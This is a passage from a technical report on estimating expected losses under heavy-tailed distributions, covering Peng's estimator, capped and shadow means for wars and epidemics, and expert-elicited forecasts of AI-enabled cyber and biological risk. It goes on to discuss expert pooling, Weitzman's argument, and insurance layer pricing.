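Raising ξ from 0.80 to 0.95, which lowers the tail index from 1.25 to 1.05, raises the mean excess from 5β to 20β. The mean excess is infinite when ξ is 1 or higher. To estimate the overall mean, the analyst adds the mean excess to u, multiplies the sum by the probability of exceeding u, and then adds the contribution of losses below u.

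Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, fit a combined model of this kind to 1,500 liability claims. They start the tail at the 50th largest claim and estimate ξ at 0.67, which makes the mean excess 3β. But their estimates of ξ range from 0.5 to 1 across thresholds and methods, so for a fixed β the mean excess could be anything from 2β to infinity. They acknowledge that the choice of where to start the tail remains somewhat arbitrary.

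### Peng's estimator

Liang Peng (2001), in *Estimating the mean of a heavy tailed distribution*, combined an average of ordinary losses with a fitted tail in one formula. For losses that can't be negative, Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues (2012), in *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution*, write it as

estimate = (sum of the n − k smallest losses)/n + (k/n) × t × â/(â − 1),

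where t is the largest of those n − k losses and â is Hill's estimate of the tail index from the k losses above t. The formula replaces each of the k largest losses by t·â/(â − 1), the mean of a Pareto loss with minimum t.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 losses. The smallest 950 add up to $9.5 million, the largest of them is $100,000, and Hill's estimate of the tail exponent from the other 50 is 1.5. The smallest 950 contribute $9,500 to the mean and the tail contributes 0.05 × $100,000 × 1.5 / (1.5 − 1) = $15,000, so the estimated mean loss is $24,500.

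Peng's theorem requires independent losses from one distribution whose tail approaches a power law, with a between 1 and 2. As records accumulate, k must grow, but more slowly than n. Under these and some technical conditions, the estimator's error approaches a normal distribution. This is useful because, as Peng and Yao (2017) explain in *Estimating conditional means with heavy tails*, the error of a plain average does not become normal when the variance is infinite, and the standard bootstrap (recalculating an estimate on random resamples of the data) gives invalid intervals for it. For Peng's estimator, the bootstrap gives valid intervals in large samples.

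With 50 large losses, the normal approximation can be misleading. In the example, it gives a 95% interval of about $15,000 to $34,000. But the 95% interval for the tail index alone is 1.08 to 1.92, and the formula gives about $74,000 and $20,000 at those endpoints. The true uncertainty is mostly upward because the factor â/(â − 1) rises steeply as â approaches 1. If â is 1 or less, the formula gives no meaningful estimate.

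The choice of k also matters. Peng and Yao tested a version of the estimator for regression, with about 200 records behind each estimated average and a tail index of 1.5. The typical error was 3.67 with k = 5 records in each tail, 0.19 with k = 20, and 0.22 for a plain local average. In simulations by Brahimi and colleagues with the same tail index, Peng's estimator averaged 26% above the true mean for samples of 500 and 15% below it for samples of 3,000. Their bias-reduced version roughly halved these errors.

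### Bounded losses and capped means

Every real loss has a maximum, which may seem to rule out infinite means from the start. A company can't lose more money than exists, and a war can't kill more people than are alive. Actuaries act on this argument. *A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution* (Clark, 2013) describes cutting off the tail at an upper limit to remove unreasonably large losses and make the mean and variance finite.

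The objection is correct, but the resulting mean can depend heavily on the maximum. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1, counting any loss above a cap H as H gives

capped mean = 1 + (H^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), for a other than 1.

| Tail index a | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 | Cap of 1,000,000,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 31 | 70 | infinite |
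| 0.7 | 24 | 208 | 1,668 | infinite |

If the minimum loss is $1,000, the three caps are $1 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion. An analyst who is sure that a = 1.5 can ignore the choice of cap, but at a = 0.7, raising the cap from $1 million to $1 trillion raises the mean from $24,000 to $1.7 million.

The mean is hard to estimate even with a known cap. With a = 0.7 and a cap of 1,000,000, half of all samples of 1,000 losses contain none above about 32,600, yet losses above that size make up three quarters of the capped mean. The cap makes the variance finite, so Catoni's guarantee from the earlier section applies. But σ is about 9,850, so with 1,120 records and δ = 0.001 the guarantee only bounds the error at about 1,150, more than five times the mean of 208.

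Chen and Wang warn that imposing a bound on an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results. One reason is that there are several ways to impose it. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, list three. For a = 0.7 and a maximum of 1,000,000, they give these means:

- **Count larger losses as the maximum:** 208.
- **Exclude larger losses and rescale the remaining probabilities:** 145.
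- **Compress the tail smoothly so that it never reaches the maximum:** 186.

Taleb and Cirillo prefer smooth compression because it avoids an abrupt end to the distribution. They write that excluding larger losses gives a higher mean than their method does, but in this example excluding them gives a lower mean.

Recorded losses sometimes show signs of a maximum. In German flood losses for 1980–2013, Albrecher and Beirlant find that the 15 largest annual totals depart from the power-law pattern, and they estimate a maximum of 0.28% of the building stock's value. They also describe tails that gradually fall faster than a power law, perhaps because insurers inspect the largest claims more closely. An analyst can detect either effect only if some recorded losses are large enough to show it.

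### How the shadow mean works

Taleb and Cirillo's method is for losses with a known but very distant maximum.

1. Choose the smallest loss to count, L, and the largest possible loss, H.
2. Replace each loss y by z = L − H·log((H − y)/(H − L)). When y is far below H, z is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, z grows without limit.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of z above a threshold u. Because z has no maximum, ξ can be above 1 without contradiction.
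4. Convert the fitted tail back to the original scale, where no loss can exceed H, and calculate the mean of the losses above u.

Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data. With c = β/(ξH), it is

u + (H − u)·e^c·c^(1/ξ)·Γ(1 − 1/ξ, c),

where Γ(s, c) is the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from c to infinity. If ξ is above 1 and H is very large, the shadow mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−1/ξ).

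### Results for wars and pandemics

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies the method to armed conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, with the deaths in each scaled to the 2015 world population. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies it to epidemics that each killed at least about 1,000 people, and its main analysis does not scale the deaths. The last row of the table shows the results of the formula above for the ξ and β values reported in the two papers.

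| | Wars, AD 1–2015 | Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 565 | 72 |
| Threshold u | 145,000 deaths (scaled) | 200,000 deaths |
| Maximum H | 7.2 billion | 7.7 billion |
| ξ (standard error) | 1.59 (0.13) | 1.62 (0.52) |
| Sample mean above the threshold | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
| Reported shadow mean | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |
| Formula with the reported ξ and β | 30.5 million | 57 million |

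For wars, the reported shadow mean is about twice the sample mean. Before scaling, 331 conflicts exceed the corresponding threshold of 25,000 deaths, and ξ is 1.50. The ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean rises at lower thresholds, reaching 2.9 at 50,000 scaled deaths. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* later put the true mean at at least three times the sample mean.

The epidemic figure seems to contain a calculation error. Only 25 epidemics, or 34.7%, exceed the threshold. The 20.1 million comes from a rescaled β that already accounts for this percentage, but Cirillo and Taleb then multiply by 34.7% again to get an overall mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with a sample mean of 4.9 million. Applying the percentage only once gives an overall mean of nearly 20 million.

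Uncertainty about ξ matters even more. The standard error for epidemics gives a 95% interval of 0.60 to 2.64. With β held at its estimate, the mean above the threshold would be about 3 million deaths at the lower end and 275 million at the upper. Holding β fixed exaggerates the range somewhat, because samples that give a high ξ tend to give a low β. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data could show the mean to be finite even without a maximum, but they argue that the variance would still be infinite and the sample average unreliable.

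The result for wars is less sensitive to the maximum. Raising H by 25%, from 7.2 to 9 billion, raises the shadow mean by only 9%.

### Criticism of the epidemic study

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal tail, which always has a finite mean, fits them as well as a power law does. Corral simulated samples of 72 from the fitted lognormal, and Cirillo and Taleb's tests could not distinguish them from the real data. A further test favoured a power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but it also favoured one for the largest values in the lognormal simulations.

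Corral also found that the fitted tail index rises with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and over 1 at the highest thresholds. The index rises in the same way when a power law is fitted to lognormal data.

The transformation in step 2 has almost no effect on this dispute. For the Black Death, the deadliest epidemic in the data, it raises the death toll only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. The fit is therefore nearly the same with or without a maximum, and the maximum affects the mean only through the part of the tail beyond the deadliest recorded epidemic.

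A third criticism is that the records are incomplete. The data contain one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. Corral lists ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb had already tested how errors in the data would affect their results. In one test they changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and in another they removed up to seven epidemics at random. They repeated each test 10,000 times, and the results still indicated an infinite mean. In the war study, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of similar tests. These checks show that the estimates don't depend on a few exact figures. But as Corral points out, resampling can't correct a record that is more likely to include large epidemics than small ones.

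Corral accepts that a power law is the more cautious choice for managing risk, and gives a theoretical reason to expect one. If each infected person infects more than one other person on average, the epidemic grows until people act to contain it. If containment brings that average down to about one, a simple model of contagion produces a power-law tail with an index of 0.5.

The risk can be large even if the mean is finite. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral's fitted lognormal gives an expected final toll of 109 million. The 18 recorded epidemics that reached that toll killed an average of 21 million people, and a power law with an index below 1 and no maximum gives an infinite expected toll. Corral concludes that such estimates may depend more on the model than on the data.

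### Comparison with truncation and median-of-means

Unlike the truncated mean, tail extrapolation doesn't require a numerical limit on a moment. But it makes a stronger assumption about the tail's shape than truncation or median-of-means does, because it assumes that losses above the threshold follow a particular curve that continues beyond the largest recorded loss.

When that assumption is right, extrapolation can correct much of the downward bias of robust averages. For 1,000 Pareto losses with a = 1.1 and a true mean of 11, the trimmed mean and median-of-means typically return 3.9 and 3.8, as an earlier section showed. Peng's estimator with k = 50 typically returns about 10.5, but it is far less stable. About a quarter of samples give less than 7, and in 23% the estimated tail index is 1 or lower, so there is no finite estimate.

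When the assumption is wrong, extrapolation can overestimate the mean. Suppose losses follow the lognormal distribution used earlier to test Hill's estimator, with a median of 1 and a true mean of 7.4. From 1,000 records, the trimmed mean is typically about 4.8, which is 35% too low, and Peng's estimator with k = 50 typically gives about 10.7, which is 45% too high. Using only the largest 1% of losses would remove most of this bias, but would leave only ten losses for estimating the tail index. *Reinventing Pareto*, an actuarial paper, warns that if the analyst chooses a lognormal from the start, the tail may be too light, in which case the analyst underestimates the expected value.

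For AI losses, truncation and median-of-means risk the downward bias already described, while extrapolation could be wrong in either direction:

- **Too high:** The fitted tail may be too heavy because of the selective reporting and large jury awards discussed earlier.
- **Too low:** Losses from agents with new powers, or from failures that affect thousands of companies at once, need not lie on a curve fitted to older incidents.

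A maximum helps most when it is low and certain. If an agent can spend only the $50,000 in one account, the direct loss from its payments can't exceed $50,000, whatever the tail index. The loss from a failure of a widely used model has no such obvious limit, and analysts might defend a maximum of $1 billion or $1 trillion. With ξ = 1.6, as in the studies of wars and epidemics, the higher maximum would make the shadow mean about 13 times as large. Both studies also had at least 25 events above their thresholds, while AI records contain far fewer comparable large losses. Albrecher and Beirlant note that insurers with few records combine them with expert opinion and data on related risks, and sometimes have to price a risk that has no recorded losses.

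## Expert judgement and scenario models of catastrophic AI losses

When no record contains the largest possible losses, analysts can ask experts to estimate them. Few people can judge the yearly cost of AI-assisted crime directly, so researchers divide the harm into steps, ask experts about each one and multiply their estimates.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study of attacks on large corporations, has six steps. The first two concern the number of attackers and how often they try. The next three are the probabilities of completing each stage of an attack, given success at the previous stage, and the last is the damage from a successful attack. The first five multiply to give frequency, which is then multiplied by severity.

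Experts usually give a range for each input. Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the expected annual loss, not how losses vary from one incident to the next, so it can't be used to estimate a tail index for severity.

### SaferAI's ransomware model

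Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for the research group SaferAI. Their worked example covers criminal gangs of about ten people who break into companies with annual revenue of $10–50 million, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without useful help from AI, the most likely values are:

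- **Gangs:** 10. The researchers assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks, then estimated the share that fitted the scenario.
- **Attempts:** 200 per gang per year. Ten people could manage about 150, while past successes suggested 350.
- **Probability of success:** 6.4%, the product of nine stages with probabilities between 50% and 90%.
- **Damage per success:** about $0.8 million. Recovery costs $650,000, and the average ransom is $165,000 because only 30% of victims pay.

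This gives 128 successful attacks and a loss of about $102 million a year.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked the inputs to two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how each input would change if criminals had an AI that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

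Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for this scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used five simulated experts, which they created by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 different professional backgrounds. The table shows the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario next to the baseline. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets where the paper reports one.

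| | No useful AI | Best AI in October 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total annual loss | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

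The columns use different calculations, which is why AI seems to make attacks less likely to succeed. The 6.4% is the product of the most likely values for each stage, while the other two percentages are the peaks of simulated distributions. Multiplying the most likely values in the middle column gives 11%.

The most likely total is also a poor guide to expected loss. If the logarithm of the total is roughly normally distributed, the range in the middle column implies a mean of about $450 million, more than four times the most likely total. For an AI that solves both tests, the mean would be about $780 million.

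The human experts expected AI to increase losses by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The mean of the totals simulated from the human experts' answers was above the 75th percentile because a few very high draws raised it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

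In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. The median expert gave these annual probabilities:

| Condition | Probability |
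|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the median expert's answers imply that the forecast for 2028 should have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

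A later survey did not show such an increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, although this event is broader and o3 had already passed the virology test. The respondents were different people, so they may have given the test less weight.

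A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The $1 trillion is only a threshold, so the survey doesn't give an expected loss. At a probability of 0.3%, an outbreak that cost exactly $1 trillion would add $3 billion a year to expected losses. Insurance Business reported in *Lloyd's pandemic scenario projects $13.6 trillion in global economic losses* that a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's puts pandemic damage at $7.3–41.7 trillion over five years. At the same probability, losses of that size would add $22–125 billion a year.

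*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates damages as well as probabilities, but only for epidemics that individuals or very small groups try to start. The model multiplies the number of people with suitable training by the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being stopped and would try, and by the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. In the main AI scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and helps attackers plan. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase Righetti values at about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median for the AI scenario was 8,000 deaths.

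Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths appears to be the median of the simulations, which have a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. A lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of about 79,000. The dollar figure is roughly $8 million per death, so it mainly reflects the value placed on lives and would be a poor estimate of insurance claims.

### What Lloyd's $3.5 trillion measures

Lloyd's has also estimated that a major cyberattack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure assumes that the attack happens, and is a probability-weighted average over three severities, from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Multiplying it by the probability of an attack gives Lloyd's expected loss of $140 billion.

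It is unclear whether this expected loss is annual or covers five years. Lloyd's describes the probabilities, which add up to about 3.9%, as covering the next five years. But it also calls the least severe attack, which has a probability of 3.32%, a 1-in-30-year event, which would make 3.32% an annual probability. The expected loss is about $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years and $140 billion a year if they are annual.

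The Lloyd's *Research methodology* explains that the economic model measures the effect of shocks on global output, compared with projected growth. A separate model estimates insurers' losses. The $3.5 trillion is therefore an estimate of lost output, not of insurance claims or the value of stolen money and damaged property. The attack need not involve AI, so the total doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk.

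Other models give much smaller totals. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* estimates losses for six scenarios in the United States, using a model of how a shutdown in one industry reduces output in others. The largest loss is $62.1 billion, from an attack on hospitals, and it falls to $6.2 billion under more favourable assumptions about disruption and recovery. The scenarios have no probabilities, so their losses can be used in a stress test but not to calculate an expected loss.

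The Lloyd's Market Association asked underwriters to rate the possible size of losses in a range of AI scenarios. Professional indemnity, which covers claims over faulty professional work, scored highest at 3.8 out of 5. The scores are opinions rather than claims data, and because they aren't dollar amounts, an analyst can't multiply them by probabilities to get an expected loss.

### Ten experts and three averages

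When experts disagree about a rare disaster, the method of combining their answers can affect the overall estimate more than most of the individual answers do. Suppose nine experts put the annual probability of a $1 trillion AI loss at 0.01%, and the tenth expert puts it at 5%. The last two columns of the table show the effect of changing one answer at a time.

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Expected annual loss | If the tenth expert says 10% | If one of the nine says one in a billion |
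|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.51% | $5.1bn | $10.1bn | $5.1bn |
| Geometric average | 0.019% | $0.19bn | $0.20bn | $0.06bn |
| Median | 0.01% | $0.1bn | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |

The arithmetic average follows from the rules of probability if each expert has an equal chance of being right. The expected loss is then the average of nine estimates of $0.1 billion and one of $50 billion. Murray and colleagues effectively use this rule, because each simulation picks one expert at random and takes every input from that person. However, the tenth expert's estimate accounts for 98% of the result, so one person's misunderstanding or exaggeration could determine a premium.

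Geometric averaging (multiplying the ten probabilities and taking the tenth root) makes sense if experts see similar evidence and tend to be wrong by some factor. If the right answer is 0.1%, one expert might say 0.01% and another 1%. Their geometric average is 0.1%, but their arithmetic average is about 0.5%. Averaging odds instead of probabilities in this way makes almost no difference here, but it gives the same result whether experts take account of new evidence before or after pooling. However, a single answer of zero makes the geometric average zero.

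The median is the hardest summary for one person to manipulate, and both biological-risk surveys report it. But the median would still be 0.01% if the tenth expert had said 90%, or if four of the ten had said 5%. If six had said 5%, it would rise to 5%.

The median and geometric average limit the influence of the tenth expert much as a trimmed mean limits the influence of the largest loss. They carry the same risk of underestimating expected loss if the tenth expert is right. An analyst who gives the tenth expert a 10% chance of being right should use the arithmetic average. Lowering that chance to 1% reduces the expected loss to about $0.6 billion, still six times the median. The analyst therefore has to judge the tenth expert's credibility, and the reasons behind the 5% are better evidence of it than the number.

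Readers can't calculate the arithmetic average from published medians. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median and quartiles imply an average of at least about 0.33%, but it could be far higher because a quarter of respondents may have given any figure above 1%. If one expert's loss model has an infinite mean, the arithmetic average of the expected losses is also infinite, however little weight that expert receives.

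### Upper limits on severity

Murray and colleagues represent damage per attack with a PERT distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between a fixed minimum and maximum. The fixed bounds guarantee a finite mean whatever the true tail looks like. They acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that modelling it separately would improve the estimates.

A rare catastrophe could more than double the ransomware model's expected annual loss. Suppose one successful attack in 100,000 spread through shared software and did $100 billion of damage. With 128 successful attacks a year, this would happen about once in 780 years. It would add $128 million to the expected annual loss, which is more than the model's baseline.

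An expert's 90% range can leave the mean undetermined. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with this range has a mean of about 2.7 million, and the worst 5% of epidemics contribute 40% of it. Suppose the part above 10 million is instead a power-law tail with an index of 0.6, close to Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for historical epidemics, and deaths are capped at 8 billion. The mean rises to about 19 million, although the 5th and 95th percentiles are unchanged. An expert could give this range without having considered which tail is more plausible.

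Xu and colleagues count only the part of an insured loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit. This is the right measure of severity for pricing the policy, but a government also has to consider the damage above the limit, which victims would bear.

### Omitted scenarios

Murray and colleagues begin all nine of their models with a human attacker, and say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), a framework from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, also includes faulty decisions by AI systems, physical accidents and failures of widely used models. It gives no probabilities or total loss, but its six categories can serve as a checklist for finding what a forecast leaves out.

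Laux and colleagues also describe JadePuffer, a July 2026 ransomware operation in which an AI agent carried out the whole attack, from reconnaissance to encryption. The SaferAI baseline of 200 attempts per gang was based partly on how many attacks ten people have time for. If AI agents let each gang make 20,000 attempts with the same success rate and damage per successful attack, the modelled loss would be 100 times as large.

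Combined losses are also easy to omit. The Lloyd's Market Association's (2026) scenario list includes a systemic failure of automated vehicles, but a scenario that would have added up several kinds of liability loss is marked as removed. Separate estimates for each kind of loss can't show how much an insurer would lose if one AI failure caused several of them at once.

### Testing forecasts of rare events

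A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Checking this for rare disasters takes very long records. By the rule of three, ruling out the tenth expert's 5% at 95% confidence would take about 60 years without a $1 trillion loss, if the risk stayed constant. Combining many different questions helps, but even if 1,000 independent disasters each have a true probability of 0.1%, it may well be that none of them happens.

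Researchers can test forecasts of intermediate steps sooner than forecasts of catastrophic losses. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three main tasks. Superforecasters' median was 16%, and virologists' was 40%. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed them, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. After respondents saw the results, their median probability of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together.

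This trial tested predictions of a fairly common outcome, so it provides little evidence on whether 0.2% is right for an outbreak. The errors also ran in opposite directions, so no simple correction is apparent. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, but participants in the earlier study underestimated how soon AI would match expert virologists on a test.

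## Setting premiums, limits and policy without a reliable mean

An insurer has to quote a price, and a government has to decide which safeguards to require, even when nobody knows whether the mean loss is finite. Averaging over the possible loss distributions doesn't help, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an uncapped Pareto tail with a tail index of at most 1 makes the combined expected loss infinite.

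Ruling out tails with a at most 1 may not be enough either. If a is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, every tail in the range has a finite mean, but the average of those means is infinite because the means grow so fast as a approaches 1. Starting the range at 1.05 gives an average of 4.2, and starting it at 1.001 gives 7.9.

An infinite expected loss can't be used to choose between safeguards. A $1 million measure that prevents half of all incidents and a $1 billion measure that prevents 1% of them would both seem worth any price.

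### Weitzman's argument and the replies

Economists have debated this problem in connection with climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that having to learn about a risk from limited data makes its tail heavier. A simplified version of the argument has four steps:

1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose that log C is normally distributed with an unknown standard deviation.
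2. The analyst estimates that standard deviation from data and averages over the values that remain plausible. The result is a Student's t distribution, in which the chance that log C falls below −x shrinks only as a power of x.
3. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. A standard assumption values it at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much.
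4. When log C = −x, the extra dollar is worth e^(ηx), which grows faster than any power of x. Its expected value is therefore infinite.

If the analyst knew the standard deviation, the expected value would be finite, because a normal tail shrinks fast enough to offset the exponential. When the standard deviation has to be estimated, a t distribution replaces the normal. More data makes its tail thinner, but the tail still follows a power law after any finite number of observations, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything today to leave a little more for the worst futures. Weitzman keeps the expectation finite by setting a limit tied to the value society places on its survival, then proves what economists call the Dismal Theorem, that the expectation grows without bound as that value rises.

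Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. In the simplified version, the extra dollar's value must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level and η = 2, an extra dollar is worth at most 10,000 times what it is worth today, so the expectation is finite. Robert Pindyck argued in a 2011 symposium that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. Pindyck found that with a limit, a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

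These replies make the answer finite, but it still depends on the limit. A one-in-a-million chance of falling to 1% of today's consumption adds 0.01 to the expected value of an extra dollar. If consumption falls to 0.01% instead, the same chance adds 100. The mean of a capped loss depends on the cap in a similar way. Weitzman stresses that prior knowledge cannot place narrow enough bounds on total damages, and the objection to unlimited utility does not answer this point. In reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to technicalities.

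Capping the losses counted in an analysis also has a drawback. With a cap of $1 trillion, the analysis would justify no spending to reduce a $100 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one. That is acceptable for an insurer whose policies limit what it pays out, but not for a government.

### Quantiles, layers and stress losses

Several measures stay finite when the mean doesn't. The most common is a quantile, such as the loss that only one incident in 100 exceeds. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1 and tail exponent a, this quantile is 100^(1/a), or about 720 when a = 0.7. Insurers can use a quantile to decide how much capital to hold, but it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. For example, if a policy has a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion payout, and that payout is already above the quantile, raising it to $10 trillion would not change the quantile.

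Expected shortfall, the average of all losses beyond a quantile, would include that payout, but it is infinite whenever the mean is. For the 99th percentile, the mean equals 99% of the average loss below the quantile plus 1% of the expected shortfall. The average loss below the quantile can't exceed the quantile, so the mean can be infinite only if the expected shortfall is.

For setting a premium, the most useful measure is the expected payment in a layer. An insurer that covers the layer from d to l pays nothing on the first d of a loss, then pays the rest up to a maximum of l − d. The expected payment is the area under P(X > x) between d and l. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1 it is

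(l^(1−a) − d^(1−a))/(1 − a), for a other than 1.

With a = 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1,000, an insurer covering the part of each loss between $100,000 and $200,000 should expect to pay about $3,070 per incident, before expenses and profit. This is (4.90 − 3.98)/0.3, or about 3.07, times the minimum loss.

| Measure, for a minimum loss of 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.7 | Damage left out |
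|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded by 1 incident in 100 | 22 | 66 | 167 | 720 | All damage beyond the quantile |
| Expected payment, layer 100 to 200 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 1.1 | 3.1 | Below 100 and above 200 |
| Expected payment, layer 10,000 to 20,000 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 12 | Below 10,000 and above 20,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 in 100 | 65 | 724 | infinite | infinite | Losses below the quantile |

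An insurer can also average a layer's price over uncertain tails. If it assigns 99% probability to a = 1.1 and 1% to a = 0.7, it would charge only 6% more for the layer from 100 to 200 than if it were certain that a = 1.1, even though that 1% makes the uncapped mean infinite.

Loss records can be enough to price a low layer. With a = 0.7, a sample of 1,120 losses contains about 45 above 100, and the average payment in the layer from 100 to 200 has a standard error of about 16% of the price. Only about two losses would exceed 10,000, and 17% of such samples would contain none, so the price of a layer starting at 10,000 depends almost entirely on the assumed tail.

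Even if every layer has a finite price, the sum of those prices can be infinite. An insurer could divide its cover into layers from 100 to 200, 200 to 400, 400 to 800 and so on. With a = 1.5, each layer costs 29% less than the one below it, so the total is finite. With a = 0.7, each costs 23% more, so the total premium would grow without limit as the insurer added layers.

A stress loss is the estimated cost of one specified disaster, such as a week-long failure of a widely used AI model. Estimating it requires no tail index or probability, so an insurer can use it to check whether the company would survive the event, but not to set a premium. Stress losses also leave out any disaster that nobody thought to specify. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a still untested method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The method keeps stress losses separate from expected losses, and its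 formula for expected loss applies only if the expectation exists.

### When pooling increases risk

Insurance normally works by pooling independent losses, which makes the average loss more predictable, but pooling infinite-mean Pareto losses makes it less predictable.

Two companies each face one loss, and they can either keep their own or split both equally. If they split, a single loss must exceed 2x, instead of x, to cost each company more than x. A loss that large is 2^a times less likely, where a is the tail index, but either of the two losses could reach it. For large x, splitting therefore multiplies each company's chance of paying more than x by about 2^(1−a). This lowers the chance when a = 1.5 (a factor of 0.71) and raises it when a = 0.7 (a factor of 1.23). With 100 companies, the factors are 0.1 and 4.

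Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, study how pooling infinite-mean Pareto losses affects insurers. Pooling raises the chance of exceeding every threshold above the minimum loss, so an insurer using any risk measure that increases with the size of the loss will prefer to keep a single loss, provided that the measure is finite. This holds however risk-averse the insurer is.

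The theorem requires all the losses to follow the same distribution, with a tail at least as heavy as a Pareto with a = 1. The losses must also be independent or have a weak form of negative dependence, in which a small loss at one company does not make small losses at all the others more likely. Losses among customers of the same AI model would probably rise and fall together, which would violate this condition. Chen and colleagues found only one natural kind of positive dependence for which the result holds, a mixture of independent losses and identical ones. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds another and proves that each further step towards an equal split makes large losses more likely.

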